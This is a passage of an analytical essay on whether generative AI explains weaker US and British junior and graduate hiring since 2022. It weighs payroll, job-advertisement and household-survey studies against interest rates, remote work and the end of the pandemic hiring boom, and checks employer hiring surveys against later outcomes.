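Recent American graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. But underemployment rose. According to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), 42.5% of recent graduates worked in occupations that don't normally require a degree, though not all of those jobs are badly paid or unskilled.

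The unemployment rate for recent graduates is still high by past standards. It was 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026 (New York Fed, 2026). For most of the time since the New York Fed's records began in 1990, recent graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic and more than three years before ChatGPT. In June 2026 the rates were 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers, according to *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

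Graduates have also been losing their lead over young people without degrees since 2008, according to Cleveland Fed research covered by HR Dive. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates fell to a record low of 2.4 percentage points in March 2024. Generative AI can't have started either of these trends, but it may have added to them.

Young people without degrees are struggling too, and not only in the United States. *AI and Entry-Level Jobs* (Laurent, 2026) collects the official figures. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 was 7.1% in August 2026. Among people aged 15 to 24, it was 11.4% in April across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the G7 group of large economies, it had risen by half a percentage point to 10.6%, mainly because of a one-point rise in the United States. South Korea's central bank found that 94% of the jobs young people lost between June 2022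 and June 2026 were in sectors highly exposed to AI. That figure has the same weakness as the raw American figures, because several other shocks hit those sectors at about the same time.

### Higher interest rates

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet made the original case that interest rates explain the fall in junior hiring. Both work at Google, where Curto Millet is chief economist. Google sells AI and would presumably prefer that AI not be blamed, but their argument relies on job advertisements and dates that others can check.

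Companies often hire for work that will pay off later, such as a new product or office. When borrowing becomes more expensive, they postpone some of that work and leave posts empty. This hurts beginners most because they depend on new openings. The US central bank began its sharpest series of rate rises in four decades in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet examined more than 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores as the Stanford payroll study. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which the two economists consider especially sensitive to the cost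 of capital. Less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth are in these industries.

They also doubt that employers could have replaced juniors with AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment that the Stanford study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch its corporate version of ChatGPT, with the privacy guarantees large firms wanted, until that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

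A hiring slowdown can reduce employment most among the youngest workers even if employers treat every age alike. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 22-to-25 group shrinks from 400 people to 300, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The 35-to-40 group stays at 600, because last year's 34-year-olds replace its 40-year-olds. A table of employment by age would show a 25% fall in the youngest group and none in the others. If hiring slowed more in exposed occupations for any reason, the result would look much like the Stanford pattern.

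The Stanford economists accept part of this argument in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Exposed jobs are more likely to need a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later, and a general slowdown in hiring would hurt them more. But they find a similar gap in occupations that few graduates enter, and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference in starting ages matters less. They also find that exposed young workers were the only group for which firms cut hiring below the rate needed to maintain numbers. The sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and volatile, so these findings weaken the ageing argument but don't rule it out, and the arithmetic of ageing probably explains some of the contrast between young and old workers.

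Interest rates are less good at explaining which jobs suffered. If they were the main cause, young people should have lost the most ground in the occupations that rate rises usually hit hardest. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Zens and colleagues (2020), who found that rate rises hurt workers in easily automated tasks more than others. The Stanford economists cite the same study, but they compared its data with AI exposure and found that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less exposed to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on credit, but AI can do little of the work. The tasks that older machines could automate are evidently different from those that language models can do.

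Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the Stanford estimate. The shortfall for young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This is limited evidence against interest rates as an explanation, because the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss what happened to software firms in 2022. The scores also combine workers of all ages, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*.

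Interest rates explain later events less well. Rates stopped rising and then fell, but the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept widening until at least June 2026. If high borrowing costs had caused the hiring freeze, it should have begun to ease.

A researcher who had worked on a study of British data made another objection in a comment under the Google economists' article. The researcher argued that interest rates affect firms as a whole, so comparing jobs within the same firm removes their influence. This is mostly right, but a firm short of money may cancel a software project and keep its reception desk open. The rate rise then hurts the firm's young programmers more than its young receptionists.

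The Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, have conceded that factors other than AI account for at least part of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs before 2024. When they control for whatever affects each firm as a whole, the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024. That answers the objection that AI could not have affected hiring so quickly, since by 2024 companies had usable tools and time to install them. It also means that the Google economists are probably right about much of 2022 and 2023, while the Stanford economists better explain why the gap kept growing afterwards. The later evidence is somewhat uncertain too, because the stricter estimate for the most exposed jobs shrank when the Stanford team revised its data in August 2026.

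### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Once growth slowed, these firms had more staff than they needed and little reason to recruit beginners. Programmers are highly exposed to AI, so a drop in programmer hiring after the boom would look like an effect of AI even if no firm had adopted it.

If this account is right, the fall in junior hiring should be mostly in technology, and employment in exposed occupations should fall only until it has lost its pandemic gains. The first prediction fails because the Stanford gap remains when computer occupations or technology firms are excluded. The same test counts against a lesser-known explanation, a 2022 change to American tax law that stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

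To check the second prediction, the economists followed a set of firms back to 2018. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 baseline to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were over by November 2022. The remaining 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 baseline.

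The peak in mid-2020 came too early for a technology hiring spree to explain all of it. Lockdowns had closed many workplaces where people do manual jobs, so occupations exposed to AI probably gained relative to the others partly because the others had collapsed. Whether the cause was a hiring spree or lockdowns, the end of a temporary disturbance explains a return to the old level much better than it explains three and a half more years of decline. The Stanford economists have the stronger argument here, although they acknowledge that more and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, which makes any causal conclusion less certain.

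A broader version of this explanation applies beyond technology firms. American employers are hiring few people and dismissing few, which favors people who already have jobs over those who don't. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributed young people's trouble to this "low-hire, low-fire" market and asked where the AI jobs crisis was. Brynjolfsson told the magazine about his own result, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

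The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that the hiring rate is depressed across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. The information industry, often described as exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates, too few for its losses to explain much of the fall in junior hiring.

The 2.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI affects occupations as well as industries, and banks, hospitals and retailers all employ accountants and customer service staff. A general shortage of hiring also doesn't explain why young people's employment grew in less exposed occupations while it fell in exposed ones. But EPI's argument about total graduate unemployment is stronger, because a real gap between exposed and less exposed occupations could still account for little of it.

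*The Impact of AI on the Early-career Labor Market*, by NACE, the American association of university careers offices and graduate recruiters, quotes an estimate from the Dallas Fed, another branch of the central bank. If every job that young people lost in the occupations most exposed to AI had produced one more unemployed person, total US unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022, or roughly 170,000 people. That would scarcely show in the national statistics, but it is a large number for people in their early twenties.

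### Remote work

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the hiring slump than AI. He told Gaines that beginners learn a good deal by sitting near people who know the job, so a manager who works from home, or whose team is in several cities, may find a beginner too much trouble and prefer someone experienced. Remote work also lets a company recruit that person from anywhere in the country, he said.

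The main evidence comes from *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), an analysis that the New York Fed published on 1 June 2026. The economists used the government's monthly household survey and an index of how easily people can do each occupation's tasks from home. They compared graduates aged 18 to 28 with graduates aged 29 and over, before and after the pandemic, both in "remotable" occupations such as software engineering and in other occupations such as mechanical engineering.

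Among young graduates in occupations that can be done from home, unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older graduates in the same occupations. In other occupations, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to older graduates' in 2020, but the gap soon returned to normal. Because so many young graduates are in occupations that can be done from home, remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in their unemployment, by a rough calculation.

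Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose only slightly, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25. If remote work caused 64% of a rise of that size, it added about 0.4 percentage points, or four unemployed people for every thousand young graduates in the labour force.

The calculation also counts anything else that has affected young people in remotable jobs differently since the pandemic as an effect of remote work. Most of these are office jobs done on computers, so the 64% could include effects of AI and the slump in technology. Emanuel and colleagues tested for AI by comparing occupations with the same exposure to it, and the age differences remained in both exposure groups. They also note that young graduates' unemployment rose before many firms used AI. However, the period they studied ends in 2024, the year in which the stricter Stanford estimates first show a clear decline.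 Remote work could explain most of the rise in unemployment up to then but much less of what followed.

The survey is also limited because it records unemployed people under the occupation of their last job. Graduates who have never had a job therefore have no recorded occupation, though a fall in graduate hiring affects them most directly.

The economists' evidence from inside one large American company is more persuasive. Its staff got more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and the youngest lost the most feedback when they were apart. While its offices were closed, the company hired fewer beginners and more experienced people. After reopening, it went back to hiring younger workers for teams that sat together but continued to choose experienced people for teams spread across several places. Interest rates and AI would have affected both kinds of team, so neither explains the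 difference. This evidence is limited to software engineering at one company.

Some readers of the analysis suggested that experienced people had taken the remote jobs because they liked them, leaving fewer for beginners. The reply was that changing occupation is hard and fairly rare, and that the share of the labour force in remotable occupations has hardly changed. This rebuts the idea that people switched occupations to work from home, for example from mechanical to software engineering, but experienced software engineers could still be competing harder for remote jobs in their own field, which is close to what Deming describes.

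Remote work and AI exposure overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. The least exposed fifth of occupations includes only two that people can do from home. But there are exceptions to the overlap. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are quite exposed to AI but must work on site, while lawyers and family therapists can work from home and are less exposed. If remote work were the whole explanation, young tellers and file clerks should not have been affected. The Stanford economists found that young people's employment grew more slowly in more exposed occupations, whether or not people could do the work from home. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 17.9 percentage points to 15.2 on one measure and 17.3 on another.

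Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that much of the link between AI exposure and junior employment disappears once they account for remote work. But when the Stanford economists repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. They think the results probably differ because of the data. It may also matter that they identify juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use job titles.

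When the Stanford economists adjust for interest rates, remote work and education together, the gap falls to 8 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment for education accounts for most of this reduction, for reasons that are disputed. The margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed jobs, so the payroll data are too imprecise to show how much of the gap AI explains once the other explanations are accounted for. The data do make it unlikely that remote work alone explains the pattern, but the company's hiring record makes it hard to believe that remote work had no effect.

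Deming also argues from timing. He told NPR that the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started it. This is consistent with the peak in job advertisements in spring 2022, and it is a good argument against blaming AI for the whole decline. It is a weaker argument that remote work was the cause. Offices emptied in March 2020, two years before the downturn in hiring, so the boom of 2021 would have had to hide the damage to young people in jobs that can be done remotely. Rising interest rates fit the spring 2022 timing much better. The early start also doesn't rule out AI as a later cause of the decline.

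### Junior and senior job advertisements

If AI is replacing beginners in particular, employers should want fewer juniors relative to seniors in the same exposed occupations. A second New York Fed analysis, published on 14 May 2026, found no sign of this in job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast.

Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?*, used an exposure score from Anthropic that reflects how people use AI. A task scores highly if AI could do most of it, it appears in records of AI use, and users hand it over rather than get help with it. The economists weighted tasks by the time workers spend on them and called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2 out of 1. By this measure, 40% of American workers are in jobs with no exposure.

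They then ran an event study, which measures the gap between two groups in each quarter relative to a chosen starting point, here the quarter before ChatGPT's release. If AI had caused the gap, it should have been close to zero before the release and grown afterwards. Advertisements for exposed occupations did fall behind, but the gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear break after the release, and levelled off after 2023.

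The economists also compared junior and senior advertisements within the highly exposed occupations. The difference between them fluctuated from 2018 to 2025 without a trend. The economists concluded that demand for the two was moving "broadly in parallel", and that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring but was not its main driver. This is consistent with what local employers told the New York Fed, as many more said they were retraining staff because of AI than said they were hiring fewer people because of it.

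Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that junior and senior advertisements fell together, with the junior ones steadying sooner. Both studies use Lightcast's data and its labels for what counts as junior, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. Laurent, however, reports figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for entry-level jobs fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose 14.7%. Those figures cover all occupations, so they don't directly contradict the New York Fed's, but they suggest that junior and senior advertisements no longer rise and fall together.

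The Stanford paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine* questions the use of job advertisements to measure hiring. It cites Wiles and Horton (2025), who argue that generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling. A job advertised as junior may also go to a 30-year-old who has done the job before. The payroll records avoid both problems because they show whom a firm hired and how old they were.

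Payroll records are better evidence than job advertisements of whether young people are getting hired. But the advertisements have wider coverage, and ADP's clients are not typical of American employers. The New York Fed analysis therefore remains a serious objection to the idea that companies deliberately stopped looking for juniors, and it supports Deming and the Google economists on when the slowdown began.

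### Studies that find little effect

A 2025 study by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, found no discernible break in overall American employment after ChatGPT's release, according to a summary by Iscenko and Curto Millet. This doesn't conflict with the Stanford result, which also shows no widespread loss of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so a large change in their employment could have little effect on a national total.

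Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's study of Denmark is a greater challenge to the AI explanation. The 2025 version found negligible effects on earnings and hours, and workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor destroyed jobs at an unusual rate. The economists found a fall in employment among people early in their careers, but when they compared workplaces that had adopted AI with those that hadn't, they found that AI was not the cause. Denmark therefore had a decline resembling the American one for some other reason, which is the best single piece of evidence that the American pattern could arise without AI.

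The Danish data stop in 2024, when the clearest American effects were only beginning, and Danish employers may have used AI differently than American ones. These points don't refute the study, but they limit what we can conclude from it about 2026.

Humlum, of the University of Chicago, told Gaines that if AI were replacing juniors, the firms using it most should be hiring fewer of them. He cited research by the financial firm Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs on more than 21,000 American firms between early 2021 and early 2026. At the firms that spent the most on AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption.

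Hosseini and Lichtinger's Harvard study found the opposite, that junior employment at adopting firms was about 9% lower relative to other firms. The two studies define adoption differently. Ramp measures it by firms' spending on AI, while the Harvard study uses job advertisements for AI specialists. A young, well-funded company may buy a lot of AI and hire a lot of people because it is growing, and it might have hired even more juniors without the software. The 12% therefore shows that firms can use AI heavily and still hire beginners, but it doesn't show how AI affected the number hired. The same kind of doubt applies to the Harvard figure.

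The most recent test covers the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI was much more common in offices than it was in the period covered by the Danish data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US household survey for June, July and August. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu found some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations suited to remote work.

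This supports the sceptics against those who expected mass graduate unemployment in 2026. It is weaker evidence against the Stanford economists, because a graduate who fails to become an accountant and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed in the household survey, while payroll records show one accountant fewer. The 42.5% underemployment rate means that many graduates could be in this position, although the rate is no higher than it was at the end of 2025.

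### An observation that would separate the causes

Interest rates are the same across the United States, but AI use varies by state. The Stanford economists grouped states by how much people there use Claude, relative to the size of the workforce. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 19% in the states that use it most, and had fallen least in those that use it least. But states with many AI users also tend to have many technology firms and many people working from home, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation than against the other two.

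Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is more promising, but firms choose when to adopt it, and some may cut hiring before they start using it.

The most useful evidence would be junior hiring figures from a company that installed the same AI tool at different offices on different dates, for a reason unrelated to how each office was doing. An insurer might give the tool to its claims department in one city in January and in another a year later because the supplier couldn't serve both at once. If staff in both departments work on site, interest rates, the end of the boom and remote work affect them alike. If hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the first city after January, and in the second only after the tool arrived there, it would be very hard to attribute the fall to anything except AI. If hiring fell in both cities at the same time, the cause would be something they share,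 which could be the cost of borrowing or a head office decision based on what it expects AI to do.

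## What employers report and plan

Surveys of employers contradict each other on entry-level hiring. ITPro's *Enterprises are cutting back on entry-level roles for AI* reports that 66% of enterprises surveyed by the market research firm IDC expected to slow it. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reports that 81% of firms surveyed by the recruitment consultancy Korn Ferry planned to increase early-career hiring over the next two years. If both samples represented the same employers, at least 47% of them would be planning both to slow this hiring and to increase it.

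Both surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in hiring. IDC did its survey for Deel, which sells software for hiring and paying staff, and Korn Ferry owns AMS, which runs graduate recruitment for other companies. Those interests may have influenced who received the questionnaires and which results appeared in the press releases, though they don't make the answers false.

### Surveys that point to fewer junior jobs

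PwC's (2026) annual survey of chief executives, published in January, covered 4,454 of them in 95 countries and territories. *One-third of local CEOs expect AI to cut junior jobs*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, reports that 49% expected AI to reduce junior-level jobs over the next three years, compared with 43% in South-East Asia and a little over a third in Bangladesh. Around three in ten Bangladeshi chief executives expected cuts in mid-level jobs, roughly the global share, and few expected any among senior staff. The 49% figure doesn't measure the size of the cuts, since a chief executive who expects to need two fewer trainees out of 200 counts as much as one who expects to need 150 fewer.

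The Oliver Wyman Forum, a consultancy's research arm, and the New York Stock Exchange got a similar answer from 415 chief executives. Nearly 43% planned to cut or "de-emphasize" junior roles over the next two years, according to VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles in Shift Driven by AI* (2026). "De-emphasize" is vague, so the figure may include chief executives who plan to keep those roles.

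Only 20% of 1,200 chief executives surveyed by the consultancy EY-Parthenon thought AI would reduce hiring, down from 46% in 2024, according to Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*. This seems to conflict with PwC's findings, but EY asked about hiring in general. A company that replaces ten trainees a year with ten experienced recruits would cut junior jobs without cutting hiring, so its chief executive could truthfully tell PwC to expect fewer junior jobs and tell EY that hiring won't fall. The drop from 46% to 20% also shows how quickly executives change their minds.

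The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which runs the GMAT entrance test for business schools, surveyed more than 600 recruiters worldwide. One-third said they were replacing entry-level jobs with AI, and in technology the share was 40%, according to Fore (2026), in *Gen Z’s hiring hell is real*. More than half of the recruiters work for Fortune 100 or Fortune 500 companies, so the result mostly describes very large firms.

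The survey behind the one-third figure may have found much the same thing as NACE's autumn 2025 survey of American employers, in which 61% said they were not replacing junior roles with AI. NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say* (2025) presented the 61% as reassuring, but up to 39% were replacing such roles, were considering it or didn't know. The one-third figure sounds more alarming mainly because it counts employers who said yes, while the 61% counts those who said no.

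The IDC survey's other main figure, 91%, combines employers whose junior roles are changing with those whose junior roles are disappearing. It would include both an office that gives its trainees a new program and one that no longer has trainees.

### The Strada survey

The best-documented optimistic survey is from the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, part of an American education charity. In March 2026 it surveyed 1,498 executives and senior talent managers at US organisations that hire entry-level staff. According to Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026), 49% were senior human resources staff, 27% chief executives or presidents and 27% general managers, with some people in more than one group. Strada weighted the answers to match US employers with at least five workers, and defined entry-level jobs as those for people with at most three years of relevant experience.

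According to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), 46% of employers that had at least explored using AI reported an overall increase in entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% reported a decrease. The Strada survey behind these figures asked how the use of AI tools had affected the number of entry-level hires, so the figures don't count the firms that hired more people overall. Andrew Hanson, who wrote Strada's report, explained the question in a webinar, Strada Education Foundation's *Entry-Level Hiring and AI* (2026). On the chart published by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, 11% of employers chose a significant increase, 36% a moderate increase, 10% a moderate decrease and 3% a significant decrease.

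Suppose a firm normally hires 100 juniors, hired 80 last year because sales were poor, and believes it would have hired only 70 without AI. That firm belongs in the 46%, even though its hiring fell. To answer the question, its managers had to estimate how many juniors they would have hired without AI. Economists with millions of payroll records find such estimates difficult, and a manager filling in a questionnaire is unlikely to make better ones.

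The sample also excludes employers that have stopped hiring at entry level, which would have reported the steepest cuts. Strada's result is therefore good evidence that many American managers think AI has helped junior hiring, but much weaker evidence that junior hiring has grown.

### Why the answers conflict

Part of the conflict is between what employers say has happened and what they expect. In PwC's *Nearly three-in-five CEOs optimistic about global economic outlook* (2025), chief executives were more likely to say that generative AI had increased their headcount than reduced it. A year later, half of those in the new survey expected fewer junior jobs. The two findings are consistent if companies have so far used AI to grow and expect it to save labour later.

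Strada asked the same people about 2025 and 2026. The share who said AI had increased or would increase entry-level hiring was 46% for both years, while the share who reported or expected a decrease rose from 13% to 17%. Employers were only slightly more pessimistic when looking one year ahead, so the difference between Strada's and PwC's results must come from the longer horizon, the different respondents or the different questions. In the webinar, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School called Strada's findings "early-innings" results and said early predictions about mobile technology and the internet had also been wrong in both directions.

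S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026* reports that larger firms increasingly expect AI to reduce employment, while small and medium-sized ones still expect it to help. The polling company Survation found a similar difference in a British survey of 1,001 senior business leaders for the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University. Allwork.Space dates the survey to 7 to 20 May 2026. According to Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*, 46% of large employers had reduced entry-level jobs for 16- to 24-year-olds in the past year, compared with 24% of small ones. In the same survey, 60% of large employers and 24% of small ones said investment in AI or automation had reduced the number of entry-level roles.

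Together, those figures mean that at least 14% of the large employers said AI or automation had reduced entry-level roles even though they had not cut such roles in the past year. They may have made the cuts earlier, or offset them with other junior jobs. Some may have agreed with the statement only because it sounded plausible. "Automation" also covers self-service tills and warehouse robots, so the 60% is not a measure of generative AI.

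Most surveys count employers rather than jobs, so a small firm counts as much as a large one. If nine small firms each raise their graduate intake from two to three, and a bank cuts its intake from 500 to 450, nine out of ten employers have increased hiring, but the number of graduates hired has fallen from 518 to 477, or about 8%. Most employers can therefore accurately report growth in a year when fewer graduates find jobs.

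Employer size doesn't explain Strada's optimistic results, however, because the Kentucky Chamber reports that the pattern held for employers of all sizes. Excluding firms that don't use AI doesn't explain them either. About nine in ten employers in the sample were at least exploring AI, so even if it had raised hiring at none of the rest, the 46% would fall only to about 41%.

How firms use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. The 22% of employers with a company-wide plan for AI were more likely to say AI had increased junior hiring. Those that had only partly adopted it, mainly to automate routine tasks, more often reported cuts, especially in administration and data entry. Strada treats thorough adoption as the difference between the two groups, but growing sales may explain both the adoption and the hiring, as with Ramp's heavy spenders on AI.

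Most of the chief executives PwC surveyed lead companies that have not adopted AI extensively. While 22% said they used it to a large extent to generate demand and 20% did so for support services, the shares were lower in other areas of the business. Many of the 49% who expect fewer junior jobs are therefore predicting the effects of a technology that their own companies do not yet use extensively.

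### AI as an explanation for other cuts

A chief executive who leaves trainee posts unfilled because sales are weak has an incentive to cite AI instead, since weak sales are bad news for shareholders and adopting AI sounds like progress. This is a good reason to distrust public announcements, but it applies less to anonymous surveys, where the answers don't affect a company's share price.

Among employers in Strada's survey that expected something to reduce their entry-level hiring in 2026, 33% named economic conditions as the most important cause, 23% a shortage of qualified candidates, and 16% AI. Similarly, in NACE's *Job Outlook 2025* (2024), almost two-thirds of members planning fewer hires from the Class of 2025 named budget cuts as the main reason. Increases in the minimum wage and in their national insurance contributions gave British employers another reason to economise. The Institute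 of Student Employers (ISE), whose members are mostly large British recruiters, concluded from its 2025 survey that "no one is telling us that AI is replacing entry level jobs (yet)".

The financial results give another reason for doubt. In PwC's January survey, 26% of chief executives said AI had lowered their costs in the past year, 22% said it had raised them, and 56% had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue. A company that had replaced many of its trainees with software should have reported lower costs, unless the software cost as much as the trainees.

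AI and cost-cutting can still act together to reduce graduate hiring. Imperial College London's *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some large professional services firms want fewer graduates both because they are under pressure to cut costs and because they have less routine junior work. A partner who has to save money will look first at work that AI might do. Without AI, the firm might have cut travel or delayed an office move instead. It might also have kept the trainees if it had not been under pressure to save money.

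Employers may also give AI too much credit for hiring growth. In Strada's survey, among firms that said some factor was significantly increasing their junior hiring, 27% named AI as the most important one, more than named any other. Managers who have just bought an expensive AI system have a motive to credit it.

### PwC's own graduate intake

When PwC's British firm took 200 fewer entrants in 2025, Marco Amitrano blamed both AI and a slowdown in investment, hiring and deal-making across the country, Mousicos reports. The economy was probably the larger cause. Junior staff go through the accounts of companies for sale, so an accounting firm needs fewer trainees when there are fewer deals, with or without AI. Amitrano also wrote in *The Times* that PwC, like other businesses, was "watching and waiting", which suggests it had not already automated the work of 200 trainees.

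A poor year for deals is a weaker explanation for the plans of PwC's US firm. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that the firm intended to cut graduate hiring by a third over three years. Spread evenly, that is about 13% a year, the same as the single British cut. Companies don't usually plan three years of smaller intakes because of one slow market. PwC presumably expected to have permanently less junior work, whether because of AI or for another reason, such as moving the work abroad.

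Mohamed Kande, PwC's global chairman, sounded more optimistic on 1 July 2026, nine days after the WEF report came out. *PwC Global Chairman Pushes Back On AI Layoff Fears* (Hill, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Companies embracing AI are hiring more people". PwC almost certainly considers itself one of those companies, but its British and American firms had both announced smaller graduate intakes.

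Kande could still be right, because "people" includes engineers and experienced consultants as well as graduates, so a firm can expand while hiring fewer beginners. His statement doesn't address the worry about first jobs, but it fits the 2025 survey, in which more chief executives said generative AI had increased headcount than said it had reduced it.

### What happened to earlier plans

Graduate recruiters have answered similar survey questions for years, so readers can compare their hiring plans with their actual hiring. ISE asks its members how many graduates they hired and how many they expect to hire next.

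In 2024, ISE's members expected graduate vacancies to grow by 1% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Record competition, lower salaries in 'tough' graduate job market*. Instead, graduate hiring fell by 8% at the 155 employers in the 2025 survey. Tyler's *Graduate jobs and recruitment reality* describes this as the worst result since 2020, when hiring fell by 12%. The members then predicted a further 7% fall for 2026, which led Isherwood (2026) to expect another tough year (*What's the outlook for student employment in 2026*). In October, ISE (2026) reported that graduate jobs had "stabilised".

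| Employers and date of forecast | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISE members, 2024 | 1% more graduate vacancies in 2025 | Graduate hiring fell 8% |
| ISE members, 2025 | 7% fewer in 2026 | Graduate jobs "stabilised" |
| NACE members, autumn 2024 | 7.3% more hires from the Class of 2025 | A "lackluster" market |
| NACE members, autumn 2025 | 1.6% more hires from the Class of 2026 | Forecast raised to 5.6% in April 2026 |
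| GMAC recruiters, for 2025 | 74% would hire finance master's graduates | 68% did |

ISE's members overestimated graduate hiring in 2024 and underestimated it in 2025. Predicting no change in both years would have been more accurate. According to the University of St Andrews' *Graduate Recruitment in 2025* (2025), the forecast of a 7% fall came largely from a handful of big employers, while the rest expected growth of 1%. A change of plans at one or two of the big employers could have changed the national result.

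American employers' hiring plans have been no more reliable. NACE's members planned 7.3% more hires from the Class of 2025, mainly to protect their supply of future managers. But in NACE's *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), the association's president, Shawn VanDerziel, described the two years before 2026 as "lackluster". The newest figure, 5.6% growth for the Class of 2026, also measures planned rather than actual hires. It is more than three times the 1.6% that NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* (2025) reported five months earlier. Many employers have made offers to that summer's graduates by April, so the spring figure should be more reliable than the autumn one.

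NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) had 166 respondents, of whom 33.7% planned to increase hiring, 54.9% to keep it level and 11.4% to reduce it. The information industry, which is highly exposed to AI, was among the five in which employers most expected growth. However, the respondents were spread over many industries, so there were only a few in each.

Britain's count of actual hires is more useful, but "stabilised" means only that hiring stopped falling. ISE's 2026 survey again covered 155 employers, which made 31,577 hires and work experience placements in the 2025/26 season. Each graduate job still attracted 141 applications. A separate count by the research company High Fliers had put graduate hiring at its lowest level in 13 years, according to HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years*. Employers also cut internships and placements,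 while applications for university-level internships rose by 27%, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026). These cuts make it harder for students to get the work experience employers ask for, even if the number of graduate jobs holds up.

The job site Adzuna had reported a 45% fall in graduate job advertisements. ISE replied that employers flooded with applications may advertise less or find candidates through LinkedIn, and that its own survey would show whether hiring had fallen as far. The survey found that hiring among ISE members had not fallen that far. Adzuna's figure may still be informative about smaller employers, which ISE hardly covers.

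These results are a reason to give little weight to employers' stated plans, including PwC's 49% and Korn Ferry's 81%. GMAC's respondents couldn't reliably predict whether they would hire finance graduates within a year, and PwC asked about the next three years. About half of Korn Ferry's respondents said they didn't know how their entry-level jobs would change, so the 81% looks more like an intention than a budgeted plan.

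In February 2026 the CV-writing site Resume.org surveyed 933 US business leaders, according to HR Reporter's *Trouble looms as nearly half of employers will soon stop hiring*. It found that 21% of their companies had already frozen entry-level hiring because of AI. Business Journal Daily's *AI driving decline in entry-level hiring, survey finds* reports that 36% would have stopped hiring entry-level workers by the end of 2026, and 47% expected to have done so by 2027. This is the boldest forecast, and it will soon be testable. Unemployment among recent graduates fell in the third quarter to its lowest level in more than a year, which would be surprising if more than a third of American companies were really about to stop hiring beginners.

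## How the remaining entry-level jobs are changing

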